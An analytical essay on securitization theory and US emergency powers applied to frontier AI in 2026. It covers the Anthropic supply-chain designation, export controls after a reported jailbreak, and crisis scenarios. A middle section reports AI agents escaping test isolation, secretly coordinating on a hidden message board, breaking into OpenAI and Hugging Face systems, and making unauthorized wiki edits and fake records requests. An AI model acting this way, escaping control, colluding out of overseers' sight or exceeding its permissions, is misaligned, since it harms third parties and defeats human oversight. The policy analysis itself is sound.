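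Congress does exercise its check. The Defense Production Act lapsed for some weeks in late 2025, and Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) records an extension to September 30, 2026. A stopgap law signed in September 2026 extended these powers again, according to The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026).

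In April, a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would allow priority orders only after the government declared a national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. The bill would also limit control of a material's civilian distribution to one year, with one possible extension of up to 180 days. It would make a routine power exceptional again, but it would also give a president who wanted priority for AI a new reason to declare an emergency.

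Another part of the Act could support either restricting AI development or mobilizing it. If the president finds a possible "direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs", competitors may make voluntary agreements with some protection from antitrust law. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains* quotes those words from a June 2026 finding about the defense industry. AI companies could use such an agreement to pool computing power. They might also use one to slow down together, as Amodei proposed, but they would have to explain how slower progress helps prepare the country for war.

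The International Emergency Economic Powers Act requires the most dramatic finding and fits a domestic laboratory poorly, because it covers only transactions with a foreign element. It would work better against foreign investors or customers. In 1988 Congress also barred presidents from using it to restrict the exchange of information, and in 2020 judges relied partly on this exemption to block Trump's ban on TikTok. Someone would surely argue that a chatbot's answers are also information. The Act's time limit may mean little. An emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, but presidents have renewed the one over Iran every year for more than four decades.

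The Export Control Reform Act imposes far fewer requirements. It has no expiry date, requires no declared emergency and exempts most decisions from the usual rules on public comment and judicial review, which is probably why officials turn to it. They cited it against Anthropic, although Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, describes the legal ground as shaky. When a foreigner queries a model on an American server, the software never leaves the country, so it is unclear whether anything has been exported. The Act also gives the Commerce Department a lot of influence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that several agencies had wanted Megaspeed on the export blacklist for months, "but Commerce has the pen".

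*Supply-chain risk designations* rest on procurement laws that Congress wrote to guard against foreign sabotage. Officials used one in a new way in March 2026, when they designated Anthropic, an American company, over contract terms. A designated company loses government business, but the designation alone does not stop private customers from buying its products.

Classification rests mainly on the president's own authority and covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls. It therefore doesn't cover a laboratory's private research until the laboratory works for the government. A company that joins a state-run project might no longer be able to publish results about its own models, including evidence that they are dangerous.

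### Who should use these powers

Writers disagree about whether the president should use these laws as they stand or wait for Congress. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) address their proposals to the president in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Just Security). They argue that Washington must treat the security of frontier laboratories as a national security responsibility instead of a business decision for the companies. The government could do this without extraordinary measures, for example by publishing standards for storing model weights similar to the security standards it already sets for the firms that build its weapons. A secret instruction to dismiss foreign engineers would serve the same aim but would meet at least three of the criteria for an extraordinary measure.

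Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, object to relying on old laws at all. They compare it to hasty software patches that programmers later have to untangle. They also cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who find that regulation by presidential action is less transparent, accountable and stable than regulation by statute or ordinary rulemaking. In their account, the administration lifted its June restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI within weeks through informal negotiation. The restrictions left no public standard that the next company could follow.

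Rasser wants Congress to create an agency that reviews the security of AI models and has its own emergency powers. A shutdown order from such an agency would be less extraordinary than the June letter on the four criteria, even if it shut down the same models for just as long, because the agency would have a legal basis and a set procedure. Companies would at least know how to appeal. The Paris School would expect the agency to keep finding reasons to use its powers, which is an argument for making those powers expire.

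## The 2026 measures against Anthropic as a test of the theory

In 2026 the Trump administration twice used national security law against Anthropic. In March the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk after they failed to agree on a contract. In June the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreigner access to its two newest models. An analyst using securitization theory would look for an official who publicly claimed a grave threat, and an audience that agreed, behind each measure. In March officials made the claim loudly, and judges split over it. In June the responsible official made no public case before he acted.

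### A contract dispute becomes a security risk

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. After eighteen months of vetting, the company held a clearance for top-secret work, and in July 2025 it won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, recounts what happened next, mostly from undisputed facts.

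That fall the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions on military use and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, which barred the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or for mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run weapons on its own, and that existing surveillance law did not anticipate what AI can do. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

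On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. He was ready to treat the company either as a danger to national security or as essential to it. Amodei publicly refused two days later.

On February 27, Trump posted that Anthropic's "selfishness is putting AMERICAN LIVES at risk" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do business with the company. The formal justification came afterward, in a four-page memorandum dated March 2 by Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei. Hegseth signed the designation on March 3.

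Hegseth relied on 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which Congress wrote because it feared that a global technology industry exposed the Pentagon to attack. The law lets the secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military information systems if an adversary might sabotage or subvert them. He must first consult procurement officials, find in writing that no milder step would work, and explain the decision to Congress. The law gives him no power over other agencies or over contractors' business outside those systems.

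Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot see, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that the Pentagon could not trust a company that had criticized it in the press. Michael weakened this argument himself on March 4, the day after Hegseth signed, when he emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote that "we are very close here".

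On August 27 the judge ruled that the measures were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's speech, that the company should have had a chance to respond before officials imposed them, and that Hegseth had violated the statute. The ruling left the Pentagon free to choose its AI suppliers.

### Another court accepts the claim

Hegseth had also made a determination under a separate procurement law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, and Anthropic challenged that determination in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. The court refused in April to suspend it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The judges weighed a limited financial loss for one company against the prospect of courts managing how the Pentagon obtains vital AI "during an active military conflict".

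At the hearing in May, two of the three judges, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, suggested that the unpredictability of AI and the government's distrust of the vendor might be enough to justify the supply-risk label, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. On September 25 the court ruled for the Pentagon over a dissent by Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson. Katsas wrote that balancing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's responsibility. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November.

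The majority had to accept only that judges should not lightly override the secretary's choice of supplier, not that Anthropic would sabotage anything. They accepted the claim to priority without much acceptance of the threat, and that was enough to keep that part of the exclusion in force.

### A voluntary framework and a compulsory letter

Meanwhile, other parts of the government were working with Anthropic on Mythos, its model with unusual hacking ability. On June 2, Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on AI and cybersecurity. He nearly signed an earlier version in May but withdrew it over worries that it would hold back American AI, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026). The final version cut the government's review period from 90 days to 30 and left participation voluntary.

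Under the order, agencies must build a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. Models above a secret threshold become "covered frontier models", and officials ask their developers for up to 30 days of access before releasing the models to the first "trusted partners". The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that the order has no criteria for choosing the partners.

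A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with safeguards against hacking. In a Reuters report carried by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, a person close to the company said the government had helped test Fable 5 and had approved its release.

At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He required the company to get a license before supplying either Fable 5 or the more restricted Mythos 5 to any destination abroad or to any foreign person "wherever located" (News Times, *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*, 2026). This included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so within hours it shut down both models for everyone.

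The reported trigger was a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. Rasser writes that security researchers at Amazon reportedly found one and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the findings to Treasury Secretary Bessent. The letter followed within about a day. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave the government's side in public, saying that the method made a cyberweapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

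In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that Lutnick had given no specific details of the concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. Anthropic understood the method to be asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws. It said the demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor, previously known flaws that other public models could also find.

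News Times reports that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions in the letter, while Dawn reports that he cited the danger of military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere getting the models. Both accounts can be right, because Lutnick named the kind of risk that the regulation mentions but did not explain why he thought these models posed it.

On June 26 he let approved organizations and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Anthropic announced in a post that Willison (2026) reproduced that it would begin restoring access the next day.

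### Is a chatbot's answer an export?

Lutnick cited two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first is the Commerce Department's authority under the Export Control Reform Act to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second comes from a regulation on military intelligence, which allows the department to tell a company in an "is informed" letter that it needs a license because its product might reach the intelligence services of countries such as China.

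Mayer Brown, a law firm, gives several reasons to doubt that these powers cover a chatbot:

- The department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export.
- A bill before Congress would extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that lawmakers thought the power was missing.
- The military intelligence rule concerns particular countries, but Lutnick's requirement covered every foreigner, whether in Beijing or Toronto.

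The government's best argument depends on the definition of "technology". Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains that the rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, which can include cyberattack software. A company whose model tells a foreigner how to build an attack tool may therefore be exporting technology. That reasoning does not extend to harmless answers such as recipes or translations. To justify a ban on all foreign use, the department would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous answers, which was in dispute. Rozenshtein still finds a legal framework of this kind plausible on its face, unlike the one behind the March designation.

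No court ruled on the department's argument. Legion, an American company that makes software for lawyers and employs Canadian developers, sued on June 23, calling the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reports that Legion dropped its claims after the controls ended. The department can therefore make the same argument again without a ruling against it from that case.

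### Licensing without a licensing law

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the letter before a House committee in July. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said (S&P Global, 2026), adding that the government makes its own assessments of frontier models. He confirmed there had been no interagency review, because such letters don't require one. When a congressman asked how the government could get the next company to come forward voluntarily, Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution.

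Kessler's answer changed what the June order means in practice. A developer can still decline to share its model before release, but it has seen what the government may do after release. DW reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. By mid-October the administration still had not published its framework, and Conner was calling the result a de facto licensing system.

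The administration may well use export controls this way again. The libertarian Cato Institute reports that Michael, who wrote the March memorandum and is vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, said the administration would likely impose them on another company that does not "cooperate". Cato complains that no company can know what cooperation requires, and that a president could use the threat against a chatbot he considers "too woke".

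Anthropic went to court in March and won in California, so Cato goes too far in suggesting that a company cannot turn to the courts. But the judgment took more than five months, whereas the June controls ended in less than three weeks. Losing its main product for even that long gives a company a strong reason to settle.

### Scoring the two episodes

| | March designation | June letter |
|---|---|---|
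| Securitizing actor | Trump and Hegseth | Lutnick, in private |
| Referent object | Troops' lives and the military's freedom to act | National security in general |
| Threat | An American company and its contract terms | Hostile intelligence services using the models |
| Audience | The public, federal agencies and two courts | Probably a few senior officials |
| Acceptance | Agencies obeyed; one court rejected the claim and another deferred to it | No vote and no ruling |
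| Measure | Exclusion from military systems, all agencies and contractors' business | A worldwide license requirement |

Both measures count as extraordinary under the rule set out earlier, which requires a grave threat and at least two of the four criteria. Hegseth took a law against sabotage by adversaries and applied it to an American company. He also skipped required steps and set no end date. Lutnick's measure meets all four criteria because he used a new power, did so in a private letter, skipped the usual review and imposed the measure "until further notice".

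The March designation is the better example of a securitizing move, although nobody claimed that the country's survival was at stake. Trump came closest when he wrote that he and his officials, not an AI company, would "decide the fate of our Country". Hegseth presented a supplier's insistence on setting terms as the threat. Neither he nor Trump described AI itself as the danger, and Hegseth had praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" directly to the company and wanted to use them more fully.

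Calling Anthropic a security threat let Hegseth try to cut it off from private firms' non-military business, which he could not otherwise have done. The Pentagon could have stopped buying from the company at any time, with Amodei's help, without making that claim. The theory's founders had this use of security language in mind when they warned about the power it gives officials.

### Who was the audience in June?

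Lutnick threatened Anthropic with "prompt criminal and civil penalties" and did not need to persuade it, so the company was not the audience for his letter. He did not need the other departments' formal approval either. Members of Congress had to ask him what had happened. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter sent on June 18, two House Republicans and two House Democrats asked Lutnick what his evidence and criteria were and who would decide whether to restore access. They also asked whether he had skipped the interagency process and public notice that the statute requires before the department controls an emerging technology.

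Lutnick probably had to persuade only a few colleagues, perhaps including Bessent, and their conversations are not public. Bloomberg published the letter within days and Sacks made a public argument, but by then the models were offline and Sacks had left his White House post. The government therefore took an extraordinary step before anyone had made a security claim to an audience outside the executive branch.

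This reduces what the theory can explain without refuting it outright. Its founders held that an accepted security claim makes it possible to justify exceptional measures, not that every such measure begins with one. But if a cabinet secretary can force two leading models offline after convincing only a few colleagues, speeches about survival matter less than the theory suggests.

The Paris School, which studies security in the daily work of officials, can explain part of the case. The "is informed" letter is an administrative tool that the department had already used to block sales of advanced chips to China. But the June 12 action was hardly routine. A cabinet secretary acted within about a day of the reported tip and used a power that, according to an expert cited in the Reuters report, the department had never used before. The school's account fits the aftermath much better, which involved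 secret tests, approved partners and a standing expectation that companies will show officials their models first.

A third reading, that the acceptance came years earlier, fits best. When Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act in 2018, it agreed that foreign rivals could endanger the country by acquiring emerging technology, and it gave the Commerce Department a lasting power to prevent this. Lutnick relied on that agreement instead of seeking a new one. But Congress had not clearly agreed to this new use. In January 2026 the House passed the bill on remote access because it thought the department lacked the power that Lutnick claimed five months later. He lifted the controls before a court or Congress decided whether he had that power.

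Vuori's philosophical reading also fits the letter. Anthropic needed a license because an official in the right position told it so, much as a ship gets its name because the right person names it. Legion argued, in effect, that Lutnick lacked the authority to perform the act. But any legal order works this way, including a parking ban, so the letter's legal force does not make it a securitizing move.

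### A feud, a phone call or a real danger

Securitization is only one possible explanation, and the two episodes may have different causes. A personal and contractual feud explains most of what happened in March. Michael called Amodei "a liar" with "a god-complex" on social media, and the government could not say why Claude was more dangerous than its competitors. The California judge found that officials wanted to make a public example of the company. The appeals court deferred to Hegseth, but evidence of sabotage is still missing.

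The feud may have carried over into June. Hegseth celebrated the export controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. However, a different department acted in June, and officials had spent the spring discussing how to use Mythos. The government also asked OpenAI to hold back a model, though it did not issue an order as it had with Anthropic. That difference could reflect hostility toward Anthropic or, if Sacks's account is accurate, Anthropic's refusal to act on a request.

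Rasser worries more about corporate influence, since an unverified claim by one company may have led the government to shut down another's product. Amazon's motives are unclear because it invests heavily in Anthropic and sells it computing power, so it stood to lose from the shutdown, but it also develops its own AI models. Its claim could still be true even if its motives were mixed.

A sound technical concern is the simplest explanation of the timing. It also fits how officials eased the controls. They restored access to approved organizations first and lifted the controls after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*. However, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position, and the government has published no test results. In June,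 officials most likely had a real but unverified worry and were less patient with Anthropic than they would have been with a company they liked. The evidence for that is much thinner than the evidence about March.

Several kinds of evidence would help to separate these explanations:

- *Dated test results.* If government testers had confirmed the jailbreak before 5:21 p.m. on June 12, the technical explanation would gain a lot. If they began only afterward, officials took Amazon's word for it.
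- *The same test on other models.* Anthropic says that GPT-5.5 could do what alarmed the government. If officials confirmed this and left GPT-5.5 alone, the danger can't have been the whole reason.
- *Messages among the officials.* Records of what Jassy told Bessent, and of any part that Hegseth or Michael played in Lutnick's decision, would bear on both the influence and the feud.
- *The terms of the settlement.* Safeguards that block the reported method would point to a technical concern. Concessions on military contracts or the Pentagon lawsuits would point to the feud.
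- *The treatment of the next company.* After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the reported federal response was an investigation by the Federal Trade Commission. No export control letter became public. This looks like unequal treatment, but limits on foreign customers would not stop a company's own agents from escaping, and such letters are private.

### A process without causes

Two American political scientists, Goddard and Krebs, have a broader complaint that applies here, which is that securitization theory describes a process but falls well short of a full causal theory. They ask whether talk of security works by frightening people, persuading them or silencing opponents, and why similar claims succeed at one time and fail at another. George W. Bush quickly framed the September 11 attacks as a global war, they note, while Franklin Roosevelt, a better speaker, struggled to convince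 Americans that Germany was an imminent threat. In their view, brief references to "facilitating conditions" don't explain such differences.

The scoring table has the same weakness. An analyst can fill in every row without learning why officials chose Anthropic, why they acted in June or why they relented after eighteen days. Facilitating conditions listed in hindsight, such as the fighting abroad, Anthropic's own warnings about Mythos and the Pentagon's earlier label, would explain a year-long ban equally well.

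Goddard and Krebs prefer to study security politics as an argument in which opponents reply. This approach fits the events of June better than a model of a speaker and a listening audience. Anthropic replied publicly on the day of the letter, the cybersecurity experts wrote within two days, and the House members within six. In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) calls the result a fragile truce. But the public argument may have mattered less than the private meetings between Anthropic's staff and Commerce officials, which the study of rhetoric can't reveal much about.

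Personal hostility may explain why Hegseth wanted to hurt Anthropic, but securitization theory explains how the security label let him reach its other customers and why two judges thought the decision was his to make. To explain more, the theory would need falsifiable claims, for example that judges defer more readily when officials cite ongoing combat. The appeals court mentioned the conflict when it refused to suspend the designation, while the California judge saw no urgency that excused skipping a hearing. However, the two courts applied different statutes, and Katsas and Rao are both Trump appointees, so either difference could explain the split as well as the fighting does.

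## How a crisis could turn security claims into emergency powers

The Commerce Department forced two of Anthropic's models offline in June 2026 without any public crisis. After an attack that killed people, officials could go much further, and a frightened public would support them. In securitization theory, a recent attack is one of the facilitating conditions, but the theory's founders wrote less about how governments turn a shock into lasting powers than political scientists who study policy making and crises.

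### From a warning to a lasting power

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the American political scientist John Kingdon asked why Washington suddenly acts on problems it has ignored for years. He argued that a problem, a solution and a political mood have to coincide, and he called such a moment a *policy window*. Léonard and Kaunert brought this model into securitization theory. A disaster can open a policy window, usually for a short time. People who already have a proposal drafted then have a large advantage, and they often attach it to whatever problem has arisen.

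A crisis creates an opportunity to act but doesn't determine how people use it. *Crisis exploitation* (Boin, 't Hart and McConnell, 2009) describes how politicians compete to define an event. Some call it an unfortunate incident that requires nothing new, while others call it a threat to arrangements worth defending or proof that the arrangements were bad. A securitizing move requires someone to claim that there is a threat, so a leader who calls the event an accident can stop the process early.

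Put together, these ideas suggest six steps from a warning about AI to a lasting power:

1. *Earlier claims supply the vocabulary.* Commissions, companies and officials have described AI as a danger for years, so listeners already have a story for a new event.
2. *An event seems to confirm the story.* A resemblance can be enough. If the power fails during a week of AI warnings, many people will suspect AI before anyone knows the cause.
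3. *Someone with authority names the threat and what must be saved.* This is the securitizing move, and it also settles what the measures will be aimed at.
4. *The audience shrinks.* The speaker says there is no time for a vote. A few advisers decide, and legislators who might have objected wait to see what happens.
5. *Officials use powers they already have.* Old statutes are quicker than new ones, even when Congress wrote them for something else.
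6. *The measures outlast the event.* Somebody has to decide to end them, and that person will take the blame if another attack follows.

There is good evidence that emergency measures last. In 1976 a Senate committee was appalled to find four national emergencies in effect, and the Cato Institute counts 50 today, several of them decades old. A post on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog adds that crises often create consensus that would otherwise be unlikely. Broad agreement in the week after an attack is therefore weak evidence that people would accept the same measure a year later.

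The evidence that emergencies need a sudden event is weaker. Excluding emergencies under the sanctions law, Goitein (2025), in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, finds only five declarations before 2019, all after sudden events such as the September 11 attacks and Hurricane Katrina. In 2019, Trump declared one to pay for a border wall, though nothing sudden had happened at the border. A president who has emergency powers may look for a reason to use them. Justice Robert Jackson warned in the 1952 steel case that such powers "would tend to kindle emergencies" (quoted in Diamond, 2026, *One Emergency After Another*).

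### What the agents did and how governments responded

In July 2026 OpenAI assigned tens of thousands of AI agents to work separately on a very hard hacking test. Roughly 1,200 of them found one another on a secret message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). They formed a hierarchy in which one agent assigned jobs to others. OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its models bypassed the controls isolating them from the internet. The models then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into Hugging Face's systems. The company had reduced the models' safeguards for the test, and its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) argues that the guardrails on its public products would have caught the behavior.

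Reports of other unauthorized activity followed. Paubox's *OpenAI agent took over a small German wiki for three months* (2026) recounts a September Reuters report that OpenAI agents had made 15,000 to 18,000 edits to a small German wiki for programmers, starting in May. Some of the edits gave instructions for restoring pages that the site's editors had deleted. In October, Virginia's governor, Abigail Spanberger, said that Anthropic agents had submitted fake public records requests through a state education website. Officials understood that the agents had not reached sensitive information, according to Potomac Local's *Virginia orders plans to address artificial intelligence cyber threats* (2026).

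The White House at first responded privately. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported in early August that officials and companies were working on secret safety measures while lawmakers criticized the strategy as "ad-hoc". In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI. On September 30, an official confirmed to Reuters that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other laboratories, though Axios reported that this inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the break-in. The commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, soon joined the Super Intelligence Force.

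On September 29, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Companies already use auditors and board committees to manage financial risk, so the accord fits risk-based framing, though it is a weak version because companies face no penalty for breaking it.

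Virginia went a little further on October 23, when Governor Spanberger ordered a statewide plan to prevent and respond to AI-related cyberattacks, a plan to harden infrastructure, and an independent review of state data systems. She presented her actions as a response to "Federal Inaction" (Governor of Virginia, *October Releases*, 2026). The order set no budget or deadline, and she did not declare an emergency.

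### The outages of November

A much better opportunity for a securitizing move came in November. Microsoft's email service failed on Thursday the 12th. The next day the Federal Aviation Administration stopped flights nationwide for four and a half hours, the longest halt since September 11, 2001. By Tuesday there had also been failures at JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines, Apple and a classified network of the National Security Agency (NSA), according to Cyprus Mail's *NSA hit by outage as US tech disruptions mount* (2026).

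Some of Trump's allies were ready to believe that the country was under attack. Hawley said that if the failures were a coincidence, it was "the greatest coincidence in the history of the world". The activist Laura Loomer called them "very clearly a coordinated cyber attack" and said Trump should come home from Asia, according to Boston 25 News' *Trump faces criticism as allies press the White House for answers*. She offered no evidence and holds no office that would let her act on the claim.

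Officials in office rejected it. Trump told reporters, "It's fine." Secretary of State Marco Rubio, who is also national security adviser, said there was "zero evidence" of "nefarious actors". Jay Clayton, the intelligence director who leads the Super Intelligence Force, said no state had coordinated the failures and that organizations were struggling to update old systems.

One cabinet member did blame AI, but he described a malfunction. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Fox News, "I believe that it's the SI" (Lichtenberg (2026), in *Homeland Security chief floats AI as the cause of outages*). He said that when a program rewrites its own code, every change forces others, just as altering one part of a house under construction does (Edwards (2026), in *DHS Says AI Could Be Responsible For Outages*). He also put the chance that the outages were not a cyberattack at 98 percent.

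The most likely link to AI was indirect. Clayton attributed the NSA failure to fixes for a flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. Researchers had used AI to find the flaw the month before. According to a *Washington Sun* report cited in *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026), bank and NSA sources gave Congress a similar explanation for the wider outages, saying that AI tools were finding so many flaws that organizations had rushed out more fixes than their systems could handle.

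This explanation may be right, but officials reassured the public before they could have been sure of it. Four days after the flight stoppage, the transportation secretary said "we don't have clarity yet" about its root cause, according to *'It's not fine'* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). Marcus Rogers, who runs a computer forensics laboratory at Purdue, asked how companies that did not know the cause could know it wasn't an attack.

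Two weeks later Anthropic said an unreleased model had cracked aspects of the mathematics behind new encryption methods. On December 2 three agencies, including the NSA, said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to the encryption now in use. The NSA's own notice called the discoveries "a significant threat", as ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* reports. A security researcher suggested that the two statements concerned different questions, because an enemy can store encrypted messages today and read them years from now. The agencies could easily have raised an alarm, but in their joint statement they warned of a risk, asked companies to upgrade faster and promised them more contact with government (The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026)).

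As far as news coverage shows, neither Trump nor any governor had declared an emergency over AI by December 4. But Senator Bernie Sanders told the Senate on December 2, "In my view, AI is a national emergency," as quoted in The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a "National Emergency"*. He warned of a threat to the future of humanity and wanted lawmakers to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, according to Mint's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI A National Emergency On U.S. Senate Floor* (2026). His speech comes close to a full securitizing move on the four questions, but he asked Congress to pass laws, and a senator's speech does not activate emergency powers.

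### Why no emergency followed

Four explanations are plausible: the president didn't want to make the move, people blamed the companies, the harm was limited, and the race with China was a reason against it. They are hard to separate because they all applied at once, but comparing other emergencies helps somewhat.

The limited harm is a weaker explanation than it seems. The agents had disrupted a start-up, a wiki and a records office, and nobody died, but Trump has declared an emergency over harm that was only possible. On August 26, the day OpenAI published its account of the break-in, he declared a national emergency over foreign-made equipment in the power grid. The White House warned that the equipment could expose the system to sabotage, according to Raw Story's *Trump declares national emergency over 'extraordinary' threat in America's power grid* (2026). No emergency followed the November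 failures, even though they led to some 12,000 canceled flights.

Harm probably matters more to Congress. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours says a veto-proof majority might follow a shock such as an incident that interrupts services ordinary people use. November's outages interrupted many such services, but no one could show that an AI system had decided to do anything.

Who was to blame affected which institutions responded. When the intruder belongs to an American company, the obvious responses are a consumer protection inquiry, a hearing or a lawsuit. California accused OpenAI of having "misled and endangered the public" by testing models without safeguards. The sanctions law that Trump used for the grid applies only to threats that come largely from abroad, and these agents came from an American company. That made an emergency harder to justify, though officials could have relied on other powers.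 Trump said in September that existing laws, including the Defense Production Act, were enough to deal with AI threats (Phillips (2026), in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*).

So the president's own choice was decisive. As in Wæver's account of Eastern Europe in 1989, nobody at the top issued the call. The leaders in that account had lost faith, whereas Trump believed in the technology and wanted more of it. On November 6, RadarOnline's *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'* (2026) quoted a post in which he urged states to accept data centers because "They are GOLD".

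The race with China best explains that choice. On November 20, after returning from a meeting with Xi Jinping, Trump threatened "tremendous penalties" for American companies that build data centers abroad, "because China will take all of them". He also mentioned "some joint guardrails" with Xi but gave no details, according to Los Angeles Times' *Trump says he'll penalize U.S. companies that build data centers* (2026). The same day, a sell-off in AI stocks helped pull the S&P 500 down 3.7%. An emergency declaration that presented AI as dangerous would have undercut the policy and perhaps hurt the market too.

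The race doesn't rule out extraordinary measures. If Trump did punish companies for building in Canada or France, he would be restricting private business because of a foreign rival. He named no law that would let him do this. The race makes him unlikely to use emergency powers to slow AI, but he could use them to keep AI development in the United States.

All of this evidence comes from one president over five months. If a successor who cared less about the AI race also did nothing after a similar break-in, limited harm would seem a better explanation for the inaction than it does now.

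### If an attack disabled hospitals

At a Bay Area conference in October, an employee of a frontier AI lab speculated that swarms of agents could take hospital systems offline, according to the Cato Institute. Suppose that one winter morning, hospitals in six states lose their patient records and laboratory systems. Ambulances have to drive an extra hour, and eleven people die. Investigators find signs that an AI agent moved from hospital to hospital faster than a human team could.

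Federal officials already rate cyberattacks on a scale from zero ("white") to five ("black"), which means an imminent threat to essential infrastructure, government stability or American lives (Matthews, *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*). The hospital attack would probably rate a four or a five. The rating guides how agencies coordinate but gives them no new legal powers. They would work from a response plan published in 2016, because the update has been only a draft since December 2024.

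The vocabulary would be ready. Officials could talk about adversaries, and Sanders could talk about humanity. Both would say that they had warned everyone.

The process could stall first over establishing the cause. Outside investigators took six days to reconstruct the Hugging Face break-in. Hospitals would hesitate to publish details that could end up in a lawsuit, and a faulty update can look like an attack. In the meantime, people like Loomer would offer their own explanation. The president would also find it much harder to keep saying "It's fine" to the families of people who had died.

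Who turned out to be responsible would largely decide whether the government restricted AI or mobilized it.

| Who was responsible | The threat leaders would probably name | Powers that fit | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hostile state | The rival government | Sanctions law, export controls, priority orders to AI companies | Mobilization at home, restriction abroad |
| Criminals using a free AI tool | Hackers, and perhaps the tool | Criminal law; export controls fit badly once anyone can download the tool | Better AI for defenders, pressure to limit free models |
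| An agent that escaped from an American laboratory | The company, or AI itself | State emergency powers, a court order, a new federal law | Restriction |
| Nobody could tell | Whatever the speaker already feared | Whichever power the speaker already holds | Delay, or an emergency on weak evidence |

Criminals are the most likely to cause a crisis. In November the FBI warned that hackers, some working with foreign governments, had used a free AI tool called ARTEX since at least August to automate break-ins in many sectors, including healthcare. Trump would probably respond with mobilization, and his advisers would be the only audience he needed to persuade. He could order AI companies to put hospital defense ahead of other customers, and the Commerce Department could cut foreigners off from the strongest models, as it did in June. Judges might well defer, as the appeals court did over the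 Pentagon's designation of Anthropic.

If officials ordered every hospital to install urgent fixes on the same night, they could add to the damage, as rushed fixes apparently did in November when they took down the systems they were supposed to protect.

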